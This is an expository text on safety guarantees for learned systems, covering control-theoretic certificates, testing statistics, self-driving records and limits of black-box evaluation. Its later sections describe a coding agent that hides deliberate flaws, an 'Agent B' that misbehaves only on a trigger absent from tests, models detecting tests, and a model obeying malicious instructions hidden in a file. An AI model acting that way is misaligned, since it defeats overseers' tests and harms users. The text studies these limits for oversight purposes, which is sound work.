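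Data can refute a claimed Lipschitz constant but cannot confirm it. If two tests 0.1 apart have margins that differ by 2, $L$ is at least 20. But the steepest change an overseer has seen is only a lower limit on $L$, because the test results would not show the plunge between 0.21 and 0.22. An upper limit has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the maximum force of a motor.

### A prior over functions

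A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate, and usually picks one that gives nearby inputs similar values. After $n$ noisy measurements, the process yields a best estimate $\mu_n(x)$ at every input and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$, which is small near the data and large far away. Together they give the overseer an error band that narrows as data come in and shows where the next measurement would help most.

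To turn this band into a guarantee, theorists usually assume that the true function is fixed, and that its norm under the kernel (a measure of its size and roughness) is at most a known number $B$. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use the following result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function stays within $\beta_n \sigma_n(x)$ of the estimate at every input at once, where

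$$\beta_n = B + 4s\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $s$ is the size of the noise, and $\gamma_n$ is the most that $n$ measurements can reveal about a function of this kind. For common kernels, $\gamma_n$ grows faster in higher dimensions, so systems with many dimensions still need many measurements.

The probability $\delta$ covers only unlucky measurement noise, not a mistake in $B$ or in the kernel. A measurement far outside the band would be strong evidence of a mistake, but data inside the band cannot rule one out, because a function with a deep, narrow dip between two measurements has a large norm and still fits the data. An engineer who is unsure can choose a larger $B$. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) points out that overestimating such bounds keeps learning safe but may slow it down.

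### Learning a system without leaving its safe set

Collecting data can itself cause the harm that a certificate is meant to exclude. A self-driving car cannot find out where its tyres lose grip by steering at random. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that learns only from states and actions it can already show to be safe. It starts from the following prior knowledge:

- an approximate model of the system, with Lipschitz constants for the model and for its error
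- a kernel and a norm bound $B$ for the error
- a Lyapunov function $v$
- a controller that is already safe in some small region.

The algorithm lays a grid over the states. At each grid point $x$ it computes $u_n(x)$, the highest value that $v$ could plausibly take at the next step, and checks whether

$$u_n(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and $L_{\Delta v}$ is a Lipschitz constant for the change in $v$. The last term accounts for states between grid points, as in the unit cube. If every grid point with $v$ up to some level passes the check, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the system will stay in that region and settle at its target, wherever in the region it starts. The algorithm then takes the most informative measurement available inside the region, updates its model and repeats the check, so the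 certified region can grow. The number of grid points still rises exponentially with the number of state variables.

In a small experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated balancing a pendulum upright with a motor of limited strength. They gave the algorithm a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. However, they had fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 because the theoretical value made learning slow. With that value, the confidence applies to each state separately, so the run lacked the theorem's guarantee for all states together.

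*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) obtains a hard guarantee from stronger assumptions. Its main results assume noiseless measurements and concern linear systems, in which state $x$ is followed by state $Ax$ for a fixed but unknown matrix $A$. The engineer knows a set of matrices that contains $A$ and may start the system only from states that are safe under every matrix still consistent with the data.

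In one of their examples, two state variables must both stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of $A$ lie between 1 and 2, and the other two between 0 and 1. At first, (1, 1) is the only starting state that is safe under every such matrix. From there the system moves to (1, 2), so the first row of $A$ must be (1, 0) and the entries of the second row must add up to 2. More starting states, including (2, 1), are safe under every matrix that is still possible. From (2, 1), the second variable would go to 2 if the second row were (0, 2) and to 3 if it were (1, 1), so one more measurement determines the matrix. An engineer who had to choose every starting state in advance could not have learned the matrix safely, because only (1, 1) was known to be safe at that point.

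Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if a linear system with $n$ variables can be learned safely, $n$ one-step measurements are enough, and their algorithm detects the cases where safe learning is impossible. In a four-variable example where each of the matrix's 16 entries could lie anywhere between −4 and 4, four measurements recovered the matrix exactly. If each run can last two steps, half as many runs are enough for almost every matrix, provided there is some room for safe tests at the start. A linear system's behaviour at a few states determines its behaviour everywhere else, so a system with 100 variables takes 100 measurements, where the grid took $10^{100}$ tests. Extra measurements can refute linearity but cannot prove that it holds at unmeasured states.

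Both methods assume that the engineer can return the system to a chosen state. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*. They assume a known norm bound, a Lipschitz constant, bounded noise and an initial safe set. Their controller follows only plans that would return to the safe set under every model in the error band, and among these it picks one that would reach an informative state under at least one of the models. The controller then learns from the measurement it planned to take or, if the system deviates far enough from the plan, from the deviation. They prove that the controller learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time and stays safe throughout with high probability, and they tested it on car racing and drone flight. The controller cannot find safe behaviour that lies beyond a stretch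 of unsafe behaviour.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues need no prior model of the dynamics, but they do need one control known to be safe, one known to bring the system back to where it can restart, and bounds on how smooth the dynamics are. In their simulations, requiring every trial to be safe with a probability of at least 90% raised the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities from 0.0023 to 0.70, which is very large for quantities between 0 and 1. The method's estimates tend towards zero far from the data, so most of the error presumably comes from safe controls that it rated as unsafe. An overseer could certify the controls that the method had explored, but would know very little about the others.

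### Independent samples and rare events

The scenario approach assumes nothing about smoothness. An engineer draws $N$ independent samples of whatever is uncertain and picks the best design that is safe for all of them. Suppose the design has $d$ adjustable numbers and the problem is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable too. The samples may be unrepresentative, so that the design fails on a new sample with a probability above $\epsilon$. The chance of this is at most

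$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

In the vehicle example from control theory, the engineer could set the disturbance limit $W$ to the largest of $N$ recorded disturbances. Because this design has one adjustable number, 299 samples give 95% confidence that at most 1% of future disturbances exceed $W$. With ten adjustable numbers, the engineer would need about 1,570 samples for the same guarantee. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of input dimensions.

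In exchange, the guarantee is only probabilistic. If the vehicle takes ten steps per second and 1% of disturbances exceed $W$, a disturbance will exceed $W$ every ten seconds on average. The samples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. An engineer can test past data for correlations and drift, but can't use it to prove that next year's roads will resemble last year's.

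Many engineers try to get more out of their data by assuming a shape for the distribution, most often a bell curve. Cheng's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (2021), found that widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate about rare events. Cheng, Murray and Burdick give the details in a related paper, *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021). Using drone recordings of cars on German motorways, they fitted models that predict a band around each car's future path, which the car should leave with probability $\delta$. They then compared $\delta$ with how often cars actually left the band.

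The conditions favored the models, because the test situations closely resembled the training data and the models were given the lane each car would end up in. Even so, the bell curve was accurate only down to about $\delta = 0.01$. Below that, cars left the band far more often than predicted, and combining up to four bell curves did not help. More data would not have helped either if the assumed shape was wrong. When Cheng and colleagues fitted a bell curve to artificial data from a different distribution, rare events were about ten times as frequent as the fitted curve implied, and adding training data made no difference. Most data points lie in the middle of a distribution, so a model can fit nearly all of them and still be badly wrong about the tail, on which a safety certificate depends.

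A guarantee of $\delta = 0.001$ for every ten seconds of driving would allow a violation about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need $\delta$ below $10^{-8}$. Methods that assume no shape for the probability distribution could reach this in principle, but the data they need grow in proportion to $1/\delta$ and would reach trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The scenario approach reached only about $10^{-4}$ with 40,000 recorded paths from equivalent situations.

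They propose to assume rules of behaviour instead, in the form of contracts between road users. For example, a driver who has signalled that they will yield may not then speed up and hit the merging car. Such a rule excludes some dangerous events, however rare, so nobody has to estimate their frequency. But the guarantee fails as soon as someone breaks the rule, and a single recorded violation refutes the assumption that everybody obeys it.

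### What could replace physics for a language model

Most of these assumptions have no obvious counterpart for a language model. A Lipschitz constant requires a distance between inputs, but adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse what a coding agent should do. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments allows $10^{5000}$ inputs that are 1,000 fragments long. No one has a kernel and a norm bound that they could defend for such a system.

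Independent sampling carries over best because it requires neither distance nor smoothness. The coding agent's overseer can draw test tasks at random from the company's records. But this supports a claim only about tasks from the same mix, and the assumption fails if someone writes inputs to cause harm.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose treating a conversation between a person and an AI system as a control problem. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to use a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl, much as a safe car brakes before a collision becomes unavoidable.

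The state in their scheme is the AI system's internal representation $z$ of the situation. A learned model predicts how $z$ changes after each message or action. The person's behaviour takes the place of the disturbance, and the designer assumes a set of actions that the person might take in each situation. A function $\ell(z)$ measures the distance from failure and is negative if the system infers that harm may have occurred. The value of a starting state $z_0$ is then

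$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \min_{\pi^{H}} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(z_t),$$

where $\pi^{AI}$ is the AI system's way of acting and $\pi^{H}$ is the worst human behaviour that the assumption allows. If $V(z_0)$ is zero or more, the system has some way to avoid failure whatever the person does within the assumed set. The states with this property correspond to the largest controlled invariant set.

Bajcsy and Fisac add a filter with three parts. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid harm, a monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the AI system's proposed action, and an intervention rule replaces the action if not. They prove that if the monitor rates the starting state as safe, the filtered system never enters a state that it represents as a failure, for any underlying AI system and any allowed human behaviour. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses the same design and criticises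 existing guardrails for language models because they typically only detect unsafe output and have no policy for what to do next.

The theorem holds only under conditions that nobody can yet check. The monitor must correctly predict whether the fallback will succeed, which requires a correct model of how conversations develop. The proof also concerns failures as the AI system represents them, which can differ from failures in the world. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark on a user. They expect learned models to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. A designer could drop the assumption about human behaviour by accounting for every action a person might take, but the filter would then have to block a great deal of useful help.

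Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid modelling the language model at all. They describe the agent's environment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and sort its possible tool calls into types. A filter permits certain types of call in each state $s$, and always permits the agent to stop and hand over to a human. From logs of earlier runs they estimate how often each call leads to each next state, and put an error margin around every estimate. They then compute the worst risk of irreversible harm within $k$ calls:

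$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

$D(s)$ contains the calls permitted in state $s$, and $C_{s,a}$ contains all the probabilities that the logs do not rule out for call $a$ in that state. $\bar V$ is 1 in harmful states and 0 once the agent has stopped, and $\bar V_0$ is also 0 in every other harmless state. With the chosen confidence, the result bounds the risk for every agent behind the filter, so the company can replace the language model without a new certificate. On a small grid whose true probabilities were known, the certified risk was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%.

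The assumptions have moved from the language model to its environment:

- The yes-or-no facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next.
- The engineer's list of what each call can lead to is complete.
- Harm is irreversible, and stopping is always possible and safe.
- The environment reacts in the same way to every agent.

Baheri and Wei built a filter for a simulated file system from 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A method that treated the observed frequencies as the true ones certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their filter blocked the dangerous calls even though the logs contained none, and it forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call. They tested it with the scripted agent and with three small open language models at two settings each. None of the 1,050 runs with the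 filter ended in harm, while up to 84.7% of an agent's runs did without it. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a file during 31 of 39 attacks. The filter stopped all of these attacks, and the model completed as many tasks as before.

The certified risk in this test was 0.00, mainly because the engineer's list of possible outcomes allowed the filter to block calls that could lead straight to harm. Counting alone could not have produced such a low figure. Even with 4,000 observations per combination, the error margin allows a risk of about 3% wherever such a call is permitted. If the list omits a harmful outcome, the guarantee does not hold.

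An engineer can use logs to partly check whether the yes-or-no facts are sufficient. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that records whether the agent has obtained confirmation, their statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations it could examine. They stress that the test can show that a set of facts is insufficient but can never certify that it is sufficient. The assumption would also be less likely to hold for a more capable agent, which might find a way to do damage through calls the engineer had classified as harmless.

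| | Vehicle in its lane | Filter for conversations | Filter for tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance from the middle | The AI system's own representation | Yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer |
| Dynamics | A known equation | A learned model | Estimates from logs, plus a list of possible outcomes |
| Limit on the unknown | Largest disturbance | Set of actions a person might take | Error margin around each estimate |
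| Harm | Leaving the lane | Whatever the system represents as failure | An irreversible call |
| Strength of claim | Hard | Hard in theory, statistical in practice | Probabilistic, for a limited number of calls |

An overseer could use a filter for tool calls to certify that the coding agent will almost never delete the company's production database. The filter would not help with the certificate about deliberate security flaws, because the agent inserts a flaw with the same call it uses to write any other code, and nobody can yet supply a yes-or-no criterion for telling the two apart.

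## How much failure-free testing can show

An overseer who cannot filter out deliberate security flaws can still test for them. In an ideal test, the overseer draws tasks at random from the same mix that the coding agent will meet in use, the agent behaves exactly as it does at work, and a checker recognises every deliberate flaw. Real tests fall short of this, partly because a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. But the ideal case sets an upper limit on what an overseer can learn from a test record with no failures alone.

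### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the agent inserts a deliberate flaw in a randomly drawn task. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ passes and no failure, the overseer can ask how large $p$ would have to be for such a clean record to have a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

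Statisticians call this the rule of three: $n$ passes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. It is the scenario approach's formula for a single adjustable number, so 299 passes again bound the failure rate at 1%. To support the example certificate, which allows one deliberate flaw in a million tasks, the agent needs about three million clean tasks. A higher confidence level or a failure during testing raises the number:

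| Deliberate flaws found | Tasks needed for 95% confidence | Tasks needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| One | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| Two | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |

The table assumes that the overseer fixes the number of tasks in advance and that nobody changes the agent during testing. If the developer retrains the agent after a failure, the result is a new system and, strictly speaking, the count of tasks starts again from zero.

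A large company could run three million tasks. If each task takes half an hour of computing, 1,000 copies of the agent can finish in about two months. Checking the results is harder. A checker that misses half of all deliberate flaws at random doubles the number of tasks needed. If the checker never recognises a certain kind of flaw, the tests provide no evidence about that kind, however many tasks the company runs.

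The test can also fail agents that meet the standard. An agent that inserts one deliberate flaw per million tasks meets it, but has only a 5% chance of completing three million tasks without inserting one. For a 95% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one in 58 million. A developer who wants to pass therefore has to build an agent far better than the certificate requires, or use a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

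A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a task once and fail it on the next run. If it is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, it will be right on all five of five tries only 86% of the time. The rule of three allows for this randomness as long as the claim is about the average risk over the mix of tasks, as in the example certificate. To certify the stricter claim that a particular task carries a risk of at most one in a million, the overseer would have to run that task three million times without a failure.

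### Ultra-high reliability

Some industries require far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft contains many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

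Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made a similar calculation at NASA. They considered a system allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in $10^{10}$ hours. A single copy under test would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

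Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Engineers can estimate a program's present reliability by fitting a curve to the times between failures during debugging and extrapolating from it. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, five rounds of fixes had cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. According to the fitted curve, reaching a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour would require removing 17 faults. Finding the last one alone would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and the tests ran 1,000 times faster.

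The reason is that testing tends to reveal frequent faults early, so the faults that remain are rare ones. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

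Redundancy would help if failures were independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ inputs. At one input per second, the system's failure probability is then about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, as Butler and Finelli show, it could be anything up to about $10^{-2}$, and an engineer would need as much testing to measure how often the versions fail together as to test a single ultra-reliable program. In experiments, separately written versions failed together more often than independence implies, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. If a second AI model reviews the coding agent's work, the overseer likewise cannot simply multiply the two error rates, because code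 that misleads one model may well mislead the other.

Engineers in other fields can use overload tests, since a bridge that holds twice its intended load will very probably hold the normal load too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference fails for software, because software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events and usually has no single stress that testers can increase. A good record on past projects doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects and the overseer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

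The aviation guidelines of the time prescribed good development practice rather than a numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method could establish such a limit with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that nobody had shown how far good practice lowers the failure rate. One alternative they discuss is designing the software's surroundings to rely less on it. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, for example, barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free tests could support that figure.

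Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged their basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test set-up and the checker could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per demand, and a newer British reactor design required $10^{-9}$. They also clarified that the limit they had described depends on the system and the available evidence, and is not fixed at $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, as other writers had commonly taken them to mean.

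### How prior belief changes the result

The "95% confidence" in the rule of three means that if the failure rate were above $3/n$, a clean record would have had a chance of less than 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/n$. To get such a probability, the overseer has to start with a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, then use Bayes' theorem to update them with the test results.

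In a simple case, the overseer is 90% sure that an agent has no flaw at all, and otherwise expects a flaw that shows up with probability $q$ on each run. After $n$ passes,

$$\Pr(\text{no flaw} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-q)^n}.$$

If the suspected flaw would cause a failure once in 1,000 runs, 1,000 passes raise the overseer's confidence from 90% to 96%. If it would cause one only once in a million runs, the same passes raise confidence only to 90.01%, because even a flawed agent would almost certainly have passed. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how often the flaw would cause failures, which overseers cannot learn from the record.

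In their later review, Littlewood and Strigini recommended paying more attention to the probability that a system is free of faults. They argued that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for a particular low failure rate. But they complained that hardly anyone collects the data needed to estimate this probability, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

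In 1993 they had shown how little testing contributes when the required reliability is extremely high. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it even odds of running for another $t_0$ hours without failure. After 1,000 hours, such an observer can't give it even odds of running for a million. In one of their examples, the observer does reach even odds for a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, but only because the observer had put the chance at 46% before the test.

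### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. If they fill the gaps with a convenient formula, the result may be more optimistic than they intended. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method then assumes the least favourable prior probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

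Let $X$ be the probability of a fatality per mile driven. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that $X$ already meets an ambitious engineering goal $\epsilon$. They also state a floor $p_l$ below which $X$ cannot lie, since tyres and engines sometimes fail whatever the software does. The assessor wants to show that $X$ is at most $p$, which is a weaker claim than the goal. Zhao and colleagues prove that after $n$ miles without a fatality,

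$$\Pr(X \le p) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n} \qquad \text{for } p > \epsilon.$$

In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal has a rate just above $p$, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Written as odds, the bound is approximately

$$\text{odds after testing} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{(p-\epsilon)n},$$

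so the assessor can convert prior knowledge into miles. In the main example, $p$ is the rate for American human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal $\epsilon$ is 100 times lower. Every tenfold increase in the prior odds then replaces about 213 million miles of fatality-free driving.

| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
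|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million |

The same formula applies to the coding agent. If the overseer is 90% sure beforehand that the agent inserts at most one deliberate flaw in 100 million tasks, about 750,000 clean tasks are enough for the one-in-a-million certificate, compared with three million under the rule of three. If the overseer is only 10% sure, the certificate requires about 5.2 million.

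The saving depends on a strong prior belief that needs its own justification. For 69 million miles to be enough, the assessor must already be 90% sure of a rate 100 times lower than the one they want to certify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, separate from the car's learned software, could justify such confidence. It would bring the car to a stop, and engineers could verify it by conventional means. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people want from self-driving cars. The coding agent has no comparable safety system against deliberate flaws. Also, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal $\epsilon$, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

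With $p_l = 10^{-15}$, the value in the example, a single fatality raises the theorem's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a fatality, the least favourable assumption is that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect. Such a car would be very unlikely to cause a fatality, so under this assumption the fatality is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

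Software updates can also add to the miles required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a car whose old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it has to drive another 19 million fatality-free miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. The same figures apply when the car moves to a new city. For an AI developer that updates its models every few weeks, confidence that an update has made nothing worse could therefore matter more than how long the old version ran without failure.

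### The record of self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated the figure of 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). One company has since driven almost that far, although road testing alone looked hopeless at the time because a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most.

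| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are large and based on plenty of data. Human drivers would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo had about 180. Even for crashes with serious injury or death, the figures imply that Waymo had about three, while human drivers would have had 58.

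An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a benefit, using a different measure. IIHS looked at about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, which it had to judge from crash reports. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

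Deaths alone are too rare for a similar comparison. At the national rate from 2013, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, with about a 5% chance of none. So even a record with no deaths would be only just enough to suggest that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. In an earlier edition of the same page, with data up to March 2026, Waymo said it had too few miles for a separate result on deaths. It pointed instead to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how faithfully the simulations reproduce the crashes.

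The road record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the record by version would leave too little data for each, and that the comparison is meant to measure the overall effect of its service. To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, Waymo relies on a safety case prepared beforehand. The accumulated miles can then raise or lower confidence in the method behind that safety case. An overseer who wants to certify next month's version from the road record must assume that the update has made nothing worse, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

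### What a failed test shows

Tests can show that a fault is present but not that it is absent. If the coding agent deliberately inserts a flaw in one of 1,000 random tasks, that is strong evidence against the one-in-a-million claim, because an agent that met the standard would do this in at most about one in 1,000 test runs of this size. If all 1,000 tasks are clean, the overseer can only put the rate at no more than 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the rate the certificate allows.

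A failure is informative even when the tests do not resemble real use. If an overseer chooses the most tempting or confusing tasks they can think of and the agent deliberately introduces a flaw, the overseer learns that the agent is capable of doing so, but not how often it will do so in real use. If the agent passes these tests, the overseer cannot infer its failure rate on ordinary tasks without knowing how the two kinds of task relate.

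A developer can therefore use a failed test to hold a model back. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. This evaluation can block even internal use. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its alignment thresholds, among other changes.

A developer has good grounds for blocking a model if it fails a test against a standard set beforehand, even if the developer doesn't know how the model works or how often it would misbehave in real use. Passing gives much weaker grounds for approving the model. If a model passes 10,000 independent alignment tests without a failure, it could still misbehave in up to 3 of every 10,000 similar situations, according to the rule of three. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million such situations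 a day would misbehave 30,000 times a day.

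## When a system behaves differently under test

A test record supports a safety certificate only if it carries over to real use. For the coding agent, the step from "it passed the tests" to "it is safe in use" relies on five premises:

1. The agent completed $n$ test tasks without inserting a deliberate flaw.
2. The checker would have recognised any such flaw.
3. The test tasks come from the same mix as the tasks in use.
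4. The agent handles a task in a test just as it would handle the same task at work.
5. The company releases the same agent that the overseer tested.

If all five hold, the rule of three also applies to real use. A longer test increases $n$ but does not support the other premises.

A language model's output depends only on its weights, its input and chance. If the model behaves differently in a test, something in its input must be different, such as a date, a file name, the user's e-mail address or the style of the instructions. An overseer who could reproduce the complete input of real tasks would not need to worry about this. In practice, test inputs nearly always differ from real ones, and the overseer has to assume that the differences don't matter.

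### Two agents with the same test record

Imagine two coding agents. Agent A never inserts a deliberate flaw. Agent B behaves exactly like Agent A unless the project contains a change made within the past week, in which case it inserts a deliberate flaw. The overseer draws test tasks from the company's archive, where the newest change is months old. In actual use, almost every project contains a recent change.

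Both agents complete three million test tasks without a flaw. By Bayes' theorem, this should not change the overseer's opinion about which agent they have, because both agents were equally likely to produce this record. If the overseer thought there was a 10% chance they had Agent B before the tests, they should still think so afterwards, and another thirty million tests of the same kind would make no difference.

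A single test on a recently changed project would expose Agent B. But the overseer has no reason to think of that test, and countless other features of a code base could trigger the difference in behavior. To be confident that the agent is not like Agent B, the overseer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developer trained it.

### Srivastava's bounds

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large an overseer's error can be in such cases. A trigger is a feature of the input on which unsafe behaviour depends. It occurs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in tests and at least $\delta$ in real use. The model need not be deceptive. For instance, snow could be the trigger if a developer tests a self-driving car almost entirely on dry roads and a customer then drives it in snow on nearly every trip.

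Let $\ell_1$ be the average harm on inputs with the trigger and $\ell_0$ the average harm on all others, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $L$ be the difference between them. If a share $p$ of real inputs contains the trigger, the risk in use is

$$R = p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0.$$

A passive overseer draws $m$ random inputs from the test distribution. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. In that case a safe model and an unsafe one produce the same record, so the overseer has to give the same estimate for both. The two true risks are at least $\delta L$ apart, so the estimate is wrong by at least $\delta L/2$ on average over the two models. Srivastava's proof is a little less tight and gives half of this. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

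$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The table shows this minimum error for $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the values for a model that does the greatest possible harm on half of its real inputs.

| Number of tests | Trigger in 1 of 1,000 test inputs | Trigger in 1 of a million | Trigger in 1 of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100,000 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| 3 million | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.125 |

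If a trigger appears in one in a million test inputs, the expected error is still more than 0.10 after 100,000 tests. If it appears in one in 1,000, the overseer needs 1,000 tests on average to encounter it once, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of doing so, in line with the rule of three. A clean record limits how common a trigger can be in the tests, but it does not limit $\delta$.

The same can happen to the coding agent's certificate. Suppose the agent inserts a flaw whenever it meets a trigger that occurs in one in 100 million test tasks and one in 1,000 real ones. It would have a 97% chance of completing three million test tasks without inserting a flaw. In real use, it would insert flaws 1,000 times as often as the certificate allows.

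An adaptive overseer chooses each test in the light of earlier results and can use any input at all. For this case Srivastava constructs triggers without any pattern. A random function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible input, and the model misbehaves wherever the number is below $\varepsilon$. Each new input then has the same chance of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the overseer chooses it, and the worst-case expected error is at least

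$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

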